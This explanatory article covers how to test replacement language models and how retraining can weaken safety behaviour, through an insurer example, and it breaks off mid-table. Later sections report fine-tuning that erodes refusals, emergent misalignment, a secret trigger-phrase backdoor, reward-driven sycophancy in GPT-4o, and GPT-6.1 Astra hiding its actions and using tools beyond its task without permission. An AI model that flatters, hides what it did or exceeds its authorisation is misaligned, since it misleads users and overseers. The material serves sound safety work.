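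If sorting claims counts as an important function, the insurer's manual process would fail this standard, because staff cannot keep up with the claims. A written plan to use the second provider would look better, but that provider normally handles only 800 claims a day and may not be able to take 40,000. The insurer can find out by sending it every claim for one working day while the first provider is still available. If the second provider turns out to limit the insurer's account to 25,000 requests a day, the insurer can switch back the same day and negotiate a higher limit.

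## Testing the replacement before switching

A second provider that can take 40,000 claims a day is useful only if its model handles them correctly, and the same is true of a successor from the first provider. Many developers have no time to check. Kim estimates that in open-source projects, 82% of changes away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only about 40% of these late changes were repairs to something in use. Few developers seem to have compared the new model's answers with the old one's, since just 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

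### Why a better model can break a working system

Prompts refined for one model can work less well on the next. Tursio sells software that turns business questions into database queries, and its prompts passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it did not sort results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". Rewriting the prompts restored the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%.

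Small losses add up in such a system, because one Tursio query triggers 33 model calls on average. If each call failed independently once in 1,000 times, about 3% of queries would contain a failure. The restored 100% also overstates the system's reliability, because Tursio's staff rewrote the prompts to fix failures on those same tests. An insurer that revises its prompt should set aside some claims that it doesn't use for the revision, then test the final prompt on them.

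A prompt does not always need rewriting when the model changes. When Casey and colleagues replaced Claude 3 Haiku in their question-answering system, the old prompt worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite, one of the candidates, as most adapted versions did. Adapting the prompt with an automatic tool from Amazon lowered correctness on one test set by about three percentage points. It therefore makes sense to test the old prompt first.

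A change of format can stop a program from reading a correct answer. Casey and colleagues rejected two OpenAI models before grading their answers because the models could not reliably produce the XML structure that the product required. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on an instruction-following test under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored differences in surface format. A program that needs the exact format would fail more often with the newer model, even though a person reading the answers would hardly notice the change.

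A replacement model may also decline to answer more or less often. On Casey and colleagues' own test set, Claude 3 Haiku said it did not know the answer to 11.7% of the questions, compared with 3.2% for Qwen3-32B, the main model they chose. If the insurer passed every "don't know" to staff, the same change would cut the number of claims they review each day from about 4,700 to 1,300. Nobody would check the other 3,400, including any that the new model got wrong. A change in the opposite direction could give staff more claims than they can review.

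Providers charge by the token, a word fragment, so costs depend on the length of the answers as well as the price per token. In Xu and Wu's instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 1,847 tokens per request, compared with 1,357 for GPT-5.5. At 40,000 claims a day, the difference would be nearly 20 million tokens. Averages also don't show the slowest and most expensive requests. Xu and Wu cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that the company looked at average and median usage before launching Sol and missed cases where usage was much higher.

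Finally, a filter may use a threshold chosen for the old model. Suppose the insurer sends a claim to staff whenever the model reports less than 80% confidence. If a new model reports 90% for almost everything, the filter will miss errors it used to catch. Moving the threshold may not help, because the model may be just as confident when it is wrong. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, gave models each input 20 times to measure their consistency. In 64% of the cases that got worse after an update, the model gave the same answer every time.

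### Counting negative flips

Choosing a team for a claim is fairly easy, and the insurer's assistant gets 99.5% of claims right. Suppose the assistant also has the harder task of giving each claim a code for the cause of the damage, such as "burst pipe" or "storm". The old model gets 92% of the codes right and the new one 94%.

| Claims per day | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 35,200 | 1,600 |
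| Old model wrong | 2,400 | 800 |

The new model corrects 2,400 codes and gets 1,600 wrong that used to be right, for a net gain of 800. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the number of such new errors divided by the number of all cases:

negative flip rate = 1,600 / 40,000 = 4%

Accuracy alone does not show this figure. A model that corrected 800 of the old model's errors and made no new ones would also score 94%, but two thirds of the new model's 2,400 errors are on claims the old model coded correctly.

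Flips occur even when neither model is more accurate. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training pictures but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If those differences split evenly, replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy.

Xu and Wu looked for the same effect in commercial language models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, by 1.9 to 7.3 points, but it was reliably worse on 5% of the general knowledge questions, 6% of the mathematics questions and 8.3% of the instruction-following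 questions.

These rates are probably higher than they would be on an easy task, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still made many mistakes. Their warning about single runs applies more widely. Across all their comparisons they found 202 reliable regressions, but comparing one randomly chosen run of each model showed only 87 of them as a change from right to wrong. It also showed 88 other such changes that did not meet the standard for a reliable regression. The insurer should run a disputed claim several times on both models before concluding that the new one handles it worse.

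### Why people miss the new errors

People who work with a system learn where it goes wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are now in predictions for elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking those predictions.

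One experiment used a game to test how updating an AI affects people who rely on its advice. Online workers judged 150 objects with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time and made its mistakes on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and ignoring the advice earned nothing. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors on other objects, they did worse than players who kept the 80% version.

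With the old version, a player who knows exactly which objects to avoid earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, the new version's errors all fall on objects the old version got right. A player who keeps avoiding the old objects then accepts good advice on 65% of objects and bad advice on 15%, and earns an average of 0.2 cents per object.

The same thing could happen to the insurer's staff. Suppose they have learned to spot half of the old model's 3,200 daily wrong codes, so 1,600 get through. After the switch, they still catch half of the 800 old errors that remain, but at first they miss all 1,600 new ones. The number of errors that get through rises to 2,000 a day, even though the new model is more accurate.

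The game's errors followed a simpler rule than most real errors, and players learned the result of every decision. Claims staff may not hear about a wrong code for months, so they could take much longer to adjust. The insurer can help them adjust faster by telling them which types of claim the new model handles worse.

### Early studies of drift

A customer who uses an alias can run into these problems without choosing to switch. In 2023, many users thought GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

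A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in that test was prime. It tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing. The critique also objected that the coding test marked GPT-4 down for adding text around its code without checking whether the code was correct.

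In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on equal numbers of primes and composites, and found that its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between March and June. The two results are compatible, because the revised test includes even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could recognise as composite. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the studies do not show that it had lost mathematical ability. Even so, the change in behaviour was enough to break programs that ran GPT-4's code directly and could not handle the extra text.

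Ma and colleagues studied a more practical task, filtering toxic comments, with five GPT-3.5 models and four prompts. On average, an update changed 10.9% of individual judgements from right to wrong. The effect depended on the prompt. When OpenAI moved its "gpt-3.5-turbo" alias from the March 2023 version to the June version, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with one that included examples.

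Ma and colleagues recommend testing "slices", groups of similar cases, instead of relying on one overall score. Their data support this. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. In their other set, 959 of 1,000 comments were harmless, so a filter that let everything through would have been 95.9% accurate, which is higher than any model they tested scored with any prompt.

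### Training a model to make fewer new errors

Whoever trains the new model can try to reduce negative flips directly. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Apple for fine-tuned models whose base model has changed. The method trains a small add-on to the new model. At each token, it pulls the model being trained towards the new model's predictions if that model predicts the right token, and towards the old model's if it doesn't.

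Echterhoff and colleagues got their best result on the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two of Meta's open-weight models, using a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The negative flip rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the reduction came from the model making fewer mistakes overall. When they applied the method to two of Microsoft's Phi models on the same test, the negative flip rate rose slightly.

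MUSCLE needs the weights of both models, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not test it on models that divide text into tokens differently. They also warn that the new model could pick up the old one's biases. The insurer cannot use the method because it is a customer of a hosted model, so it has to find the flips by testing and have staff check the types of claim where flips are most common.

### Building the test set

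The insurer should draw most of its test claims at random from its own records, because a public benchmark contains few water-damage claims with missing policy numbers. The sample should cover a full year, since storms and frozen pipes are seasonal. Experienced staff should decide the right answer to each claim without seeing either model's answer. If the insurer used the old model's answers as the standard, every correction by the new model would count as an error.

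Rare but serious cases need a separate test. If 120 of the 40,000 daily claims are urgent injuries, a random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about nine, too few to judge how well the replacement handles them. The insurer can instead take 300 urgent claims from two and a half days of records. It should report the result separately, because even a complete failure on urgent injuries would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

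In *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, Nagvekar (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases for each application, including unusual and safety-sensitive ones, and setting pass marks in advance. Nagvekar also warns against changing the model and the API version together. If the insurer changed both on one day and its software began rejecting answers, it would not know which change to reverse. The test should also record response times and costs, which OpenAI advises customers to compare before they switch.

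The most accurate candidate may still be the wrong choice. Casey and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and was not available in every region they served. They chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for requests that involved files.

### How many tests are enough

If a model fails on a share p of claims, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of claims therefore has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of passing 300 tests in a row. After 300 tests with no failures, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit after n tests with no failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

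| Tests with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures per day in 40,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

The replacement could pass 300 tests without a failure and still fail on about one of the 120 urgent injury claims each day. If one is too many, testing alone is not enough, and a person should review each of these claims.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future claims, so running one claim 300 times does not count as 300 tests. It also assumes that someone notices every failure. The best automated grader that Casey and colleagues tried passed about 38% of the wrong answers in their test set, by their estimate from a small sample. If a grader missed that share of failures, 300 tests without a recorded failure would leave a failure rate of up to about 1.6% possible, not 1%.

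Comparing two imperfect models takes more test cases than people often expect. In a sample of 1,000 claims, the insurer would expect about 60 codes to change from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a net gain of two percentage points. Because of chance variation, that measured gain could reflect a true gain of anywhere from almost zero to four points. With 4,000 claims, the range narrows to between one and three points.

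### Running both models, then switching in stages

A fixed test set cannot include a type of claim that first appears next month. The insurer's two-week parallel run can catch such claims, but it produces 560,000 pairs of answers, far more than anyone can read.

Reviewers should spend most of their time on claims where the models disagree, because these include every negative flip. The cause codes would produce at least 4,000 disagreements a day, so reviewers would still have to work from a random sample. They should also check some claims where the models agree. Both models are wrong about 800 codes a day, and if they often make the same mistake, reviewing only disagreements would miss it.

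When the staged switch begins, the insurer should send the new model a random 5% of claims, or 2,000 a day, so that both models handle the same mix of claims on the same day. If it started with the simplest claims, the new model would look better than it is.

A stop rule should allow for ordinary variation. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the new model's codes each day. At the expected error rate of 6%, they would find about 18 errors. If the rule is to stop at 30 errors, a model performing as expected would trigger it on fewer than one day in 100. If the error rate had doubled to 12%, the rule would catch it on about seven days in eight. A limit of 20 would catch smaller problems but cause false alarms on about a third of days, and staff would soon ignore it.

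The rules for switching should be stricter for serious errors. One urgent injury claim sent to an inbox that nobody reads should stop the switch until someone finds the cause. The rules should also cover rejected outputs, response times and costs, since a model can give good answers and still be too slow for 40,000 claims a day.

### Errors and silent redirection

An insurer that misses a retirement date may get an error or answers from a model it has never tested. Google redirected requests for several retired Gemini models to newer ones. Microsoft lets customers with Standard deployments on Azure choose among three settings.

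| Setting | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade when a new default is set | The model can change well before retirement | An untested model takes over early |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | The model changes at retirement | An untested model takes over on a known date |
| Never upgrade | Requests fail after retirement with the error "410 Gone" | The service stops |

Microsoft upgrades one region at a time, so a company that works in several regions may have two models running at once. The upgrade settings do not apply to customers with reserved capacity, who always have to switch models themselves, or to customers using preview models, whom Microsoft can force to upgrade.

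Nagvekar recommends manual upgrades for high-risk or regulated applications, automatic upgrades when the old model expires for important ones, and automatic upgrades to each new default for the rest. This is sensible where the main danger is a wrong answer. But the insurer's staff can sort only 30,000 claims a day, so for routing, an untested model may do less harm than no model. The insurer could set routing to upgrade at expiry as a safety net and still aim to finish its own tested switch well before then. Letters refusing a claim can wait a day, so a failed request would be better than a letter from an untested model.

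People usually notice failed requests sooner than wrong answers. If every request fails at nine in the morning, claims pile up and someone investigates. If the provider instead redirects requests to the new model, then in our example it will get 1,600 cause codes wrong each day that the old model got right, or 48,000 after 30 days. Kim's data suggest that errors prompt repairs. In the week after Anthropic shut down three of its models, developers made fixes at 25 times the earlier rate.

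Software can also hide an error. In about 8% of the migrations that Kim's coders confirmed as genuine, the application disguised the failure as normal output, such as an empty result or an apology. One app for identifying dog breeds told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. The insurer's program should raise an alarm when a request fails and never fill in a default answer.

To detect a redirect, the insurer can record the model identifier returned with each response, as Xu and Wu did, and raise an alarm if it changes. It should not rely on the identifier alone, because a provider might keep the old name. Each morning it could also send the model 100 past claims whose causes the old model has always coded correctly. If the provider had switched overnight to the new model in the example, that model would have about a 99% chance of miscoding at least one of them.

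## Retraining without losing safety behaviour

The insurer's tests use past claims, and hardly any of them contain a harmful request. A new model could therefore pass every test and still help a customer forge a repair invoice. This gap matters most after retraining, which can weaken refusals while improving the model's ordinary work.

Suppose the insurer downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 past conversations to answer customers' questions about their policies. The conversations are polite, and helping was the right response in every one. Training on them can still make the model less safe, which nobody at the insurer would expect.

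### Forgetting

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make a set of example answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. If the examples contain no harmful requests, the sum stays the same when the model stops refusing them. Training can therefore overwrite the refusals without any penalty. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

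To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that got a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
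|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 105 very harmful answers out of 330, compared with 18 before. The models still did ordinary tasks well, so a test of their usefulness would not have revealed the decline in safety. The decline was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. An insurer would care about fraud in particular.

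Forgetting may be only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues also suggest that being helpful can conflict with being harmless, so training on examples in which the model always helps could shift the balance towards helpfulness. Their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

These percentages are historical, because both models date from 2023 and companies have since changed their safety training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But jailbreaks don't change a model's weights as retraining does, so resistance to them is not evidence that safety behaviour would survive retraining.

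### Safety training that acts mainly on the first words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that begins "I can't help with that" will usually continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied Llama 2 and Google's Gemma models, argues that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens and has much less effect on the rest of the answer.

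This would explain why harmless fine-tuning can make a model so much less safe. Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 98% of harmful requests and gives a harmful answer to 90% of the rest. It then answers 1.8% of all harmful requests harmfully. The responses in the insurer's 20,000 conversations all open helpfully, and training on them might lower the share of refusals to 75%. The model would then give harmful answers to 22.5% of harmful requests, even though the training hadn't changed how it continues an answer.

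One remedy, proposed in the 2024 paper, is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens. Another is to make the original safety training affect the whole answer. If the model in the example continued harmfully in only 30% of the cases where it no longer refused, the same loss of refusals would produce harmful answers to 7.5% of requests.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tried the second approach by giving three models their safety training in stages. The researchers measured how much the training reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. The total reduction was about three times as large as with a standard method, and 2.7 times as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. The models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the first words of an answer. These results are encouraging, but such attacks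 don't change the weights either, so researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the training survives later fine-tuning.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's internal state after inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The later the marker was inserted, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using that state. The model therefore still carries information about harm deep into an answer, even when it goes on writing. An owner could use that information to interrupt a harmful answer, after checking that the fine-tuned model still has it.

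### Narrow training with broad effects

Weakened refusals matter only when somebody makes a harmful request. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task leads to bad behaviour on many unrelated ones. A customer who asks a misaligned model a harmless question about a damp wall might get dangerous advice.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both versions, so the difference in behaviour must have come from the intent the examples implied.

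The 2026 paper proposes an explanation based on personas, which are characters a model can write as. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and particular patterns in those numbers correspond to a persona. The researchers found that harmful training data from four unrelated fields drew on the same small set of patterns, which existed before fine-tuning. When they blocked these patterns throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.

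In the same paper, editing the weights afterwards did not remove the problem, so prevention seems to work better than repair. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields also made the misalignment worse. If a few of the insurer's agents had misled customers about what their policies excluded, training on their conversations might do more damage if they covered motor, home and travel insurance than if they all concerned one product.

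Changing the pace of training is unlikely to solve the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly preserved broad alignment while the model learned the narrow task equally well. They also found that the damage varied by question, and that they could predict which questions would be affected from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. An owner with access to the weights could use such predictions to decide where to test most heavily.

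Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) points out that the competing explanations come from different models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. It describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including those that train only a tiny add-on to the model. There is therefore much better reason to expect current models to show emergent misalignment than to reproduce the exact percentages from 2023.

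The size of the effect is much less certain. The same paper cites research in which scoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changed the measured rate. Some of the bad advice that looks like misalignment may also come from a general loss of ability in a damaged model. The 27.7% figure is therefore useful for comparing versions within one experiment, but it does not predict how often the insurer's model would misbehave.

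*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark designed to avoid these confusions. It measures how eight kinds of misaligned behaviour change between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and reports refusals, coherence and ability separately. It also pairs each harmful set of training data with a similar harmless one. The insurer could make a similar comparison by fine-tuning one copy of its model on all 20,000 conversations and another on the same set without the conversations from agents it distrusts. If only the first copy misbehaves, the excluded conversations are probably the cause.

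### A new reward that outweighs an old one

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals largely determine how the trained model behaves.

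Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the company's main reward signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and user approval has the rest, the two answers get these totals:

honest = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)

flattering = 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is above 0.625. At 0.65, it leads by only 0.66 to 0.64, so the company's test would find no flattery, even though a small drop in w would make the model flatter.

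Now suppose another team improves the model's memory of past conversations, so its flattery becomes more personal and users give it 1.0 instead of 0.9. If the company still trained on the main signal alone, this would make no difference. Together with the new weights, the memory change raises the flattering answer's score to 0.675, so training favours that answer. A company that tested the two changes separately would have approved both.

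### Training on the system's own outputs

A deployed system also affects the data its owner will later use to retrain it. Users can rate only the answers the model has shown them. OpenAI also trains new versions partly on responses written by existing models. If those responses share an unnoticed fault, the new model will probably learn it too.

The insurer could make this mistake with its claims records. Suppose it receives 100 claims a day about leaks from a neighbour's flat. These should go to the liability team, but the old assistant sends them all to the water-damage team. Staff correct 20 of the records each day, and the water-damage team handles the other 80. After a year, 80% of the records for these claims name the wrong team.

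A model trained on these records would learn that water damage was the right answer. In a test on the same records, a model that made the old mistake every time would score 80% on these claims, while a perfect model would score 20%.

As well as having staff relabel the test claims from scratch, the insurer could have people sort a random 1% of all claims (400 a day) before the assistant sees them. This would give it about 365 correctly labelled neighbour-leak claims a year, enough to reveal the fault and begin to correct it.

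### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the update.

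In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, was more detailed and more tentative. The update had combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

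OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No launch-blocking problem reported | They focused on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
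| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Its measures did not reveal sycophancy |

OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences and how much they use the model. The update had trained the model to earn good ratings, so the trial partly measured how well the training had worked. That made the trial weaker evidence than it looked, and it could not show whether the ratings were a good guide to what people needed.

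The testers' unease was also vague, as they had not named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no test for it in its release process. It had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' impressions, and it relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

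The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full update was in use for roughly three to four days. OpenAI could limit the damage by rolling back because it still had the earlier version, although rolling back has its own risks.

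Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination (stating made-up things as fact), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only impressions it could not quantify. It had previously used its deception and hallucination tests mainly to track progress. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it had not proactively announced this one.

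Both accounts are OpenAI's explanations of its own decision, but the second is unusually useful because it describes a warning that the company received and overruled.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI shelved

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had been due in October and was meant for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex.

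OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. In tests, however, it sometimes hid what it had or hadn't done during a task, and it used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). These faults matter more in a model that acts for people than in one that only answers them, because users can ignore a bad answer but may not discover an unauthorised action that the model fails to report.

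Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, one about keeping to the authorised task and one about reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). In one test of difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in 10% of cases, it would have performed far better than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse than the model it was going to replace.

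| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Flattery, and encouragement of harmful feelings and impulses | Hiding its actions and exceeding its task |
| Warning before release | Some testers' impressions | Worse results than its predecessor on two evaluations |
| Reason to release it | Good test results and a favourable user trial | Better work without human help |
| Decision | Released, then reversed within days | Not released |

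OpenAI seems to have changed its practice. In 2025 its tests of deception usually did not block a launch, but in 2026 deception helped to stop one. The second decision was also easier, however, because the warning came from formal evaluations. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore did not test OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions even when evaluation results are good. The news reports also do not link the model's faults to a particular change in training, so they do not show that a new reward was responsible again.

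OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A check just before public release would come too late to prevent harm inside the company.

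### Adding safety examples to the training data

The most direct way to counter forgetting is to include harmful requests and suitable refusals among the training examples. Qi and colleagues tried this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca.

| Safety examples added | Very harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so even the best result undid less than half of the damage. Doubling the safety examples from 500 to 1,000 did not help. The rate rose slightly, by about eight answers out of 330, which could easily be chance. Qi and colleagues were not surprised that damage remained, because the original model had learned its safety behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the added examples only gave it refusals to imitate.

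The insurer should therefore add safety examples but not rely on them. It should also check that the model has not started refusing ordinary questions. A customer who asks how thieves usually break into a house may just want to choose a better lock.

Screening training data can catch many harmful examples if the filter is good enough. When Qi and colleagues tested existing filters on 100 plainly harmful instructions, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17, Perspective flagged 4 and GPT-4 flagged all 100. But removing harmful material could not have prevented the loss of safety behaviour from training on Alpaca, because that loss came from ordinary, useful answers.

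### Rerunning every safety test

After each update, the owner should rerun every safety test, including ones that seem unrelated to the change. Emergent misalignment can appear in subjects unrelated to the training data, and Qi and colleagues found that some categories of harm worsened more than others. If the insurer had trained its model on questions about home insurance and rerun only the tests about homes, it could miss that the model now helps with fraud.

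The safety examples used in training should not also appear in the tests. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse those particular requests, and its score will improve more than its behaviour does.

A complete set of old tests can still miss a new kind of fault, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, or a deliberate attack. Qi and colleagues trained a model to behave badly when a request contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, the model gave very harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests, compared with 5.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Alpaca's system prompt before any fine-tuning. Adding the phrase raised the rate to 63.3%. An owner who buys training data from a stranger therefore needs to know where the data came from, as well as how the finished model scores.

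### Comparing with the version in use

A fixed limit can hide a large decline in safety. Suppose the insurer rejects any model that answers more than 5% of harmful requests. If the deployed model answers 0.5% and the retrained one 4%, the retrained model passes even though it gives eight times as many harmful answers. The insurer should also compare the retrained model with the deployed one, using the same requests, settings and judge. Differences between judges then matter less, because the same judge scores both models.

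Comparing each version only with the one before can let a slow decline go unnoticed. If every update added half a percentage point and the insurer accepted each one, ten updates would add five points. Most of the experiments above compare a model before and after a single round of fine-tuning, so they can't show whether small losses from repeated updates add up. This matters in practice because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. The insurer should keep the results from the first version it approved and compare every later version's results with those too.

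Small changes in how often a model answers harmful requests are hard to measure. On a test of 330 harmful requests, a model that answers 1% would give about three harmful answers and one that answers 2% would give about seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The insurer would need to test each version on about 2,300 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. It could use fewer if both models responded consistently to most of the same requests.

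### Agreeing the limits in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before it goes on sale, but software that its maker keeps retraining would need repeated reviews. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit its planned changes with the original application. The plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

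For example, the maker of software used to detect strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan would state how many scans the maker will use and how accurate the retrained software must be. The maker could not rely on this plan to retrain the software to detect tumours as well, because the plan covers only strokes.

The insurer needs no permission from the FDA, but it could use the same three parts in a plan for retraining its model every three months.

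| Part of the plan | What the insurer might write |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Train on the last three months' conversations; change no other component at the same time |
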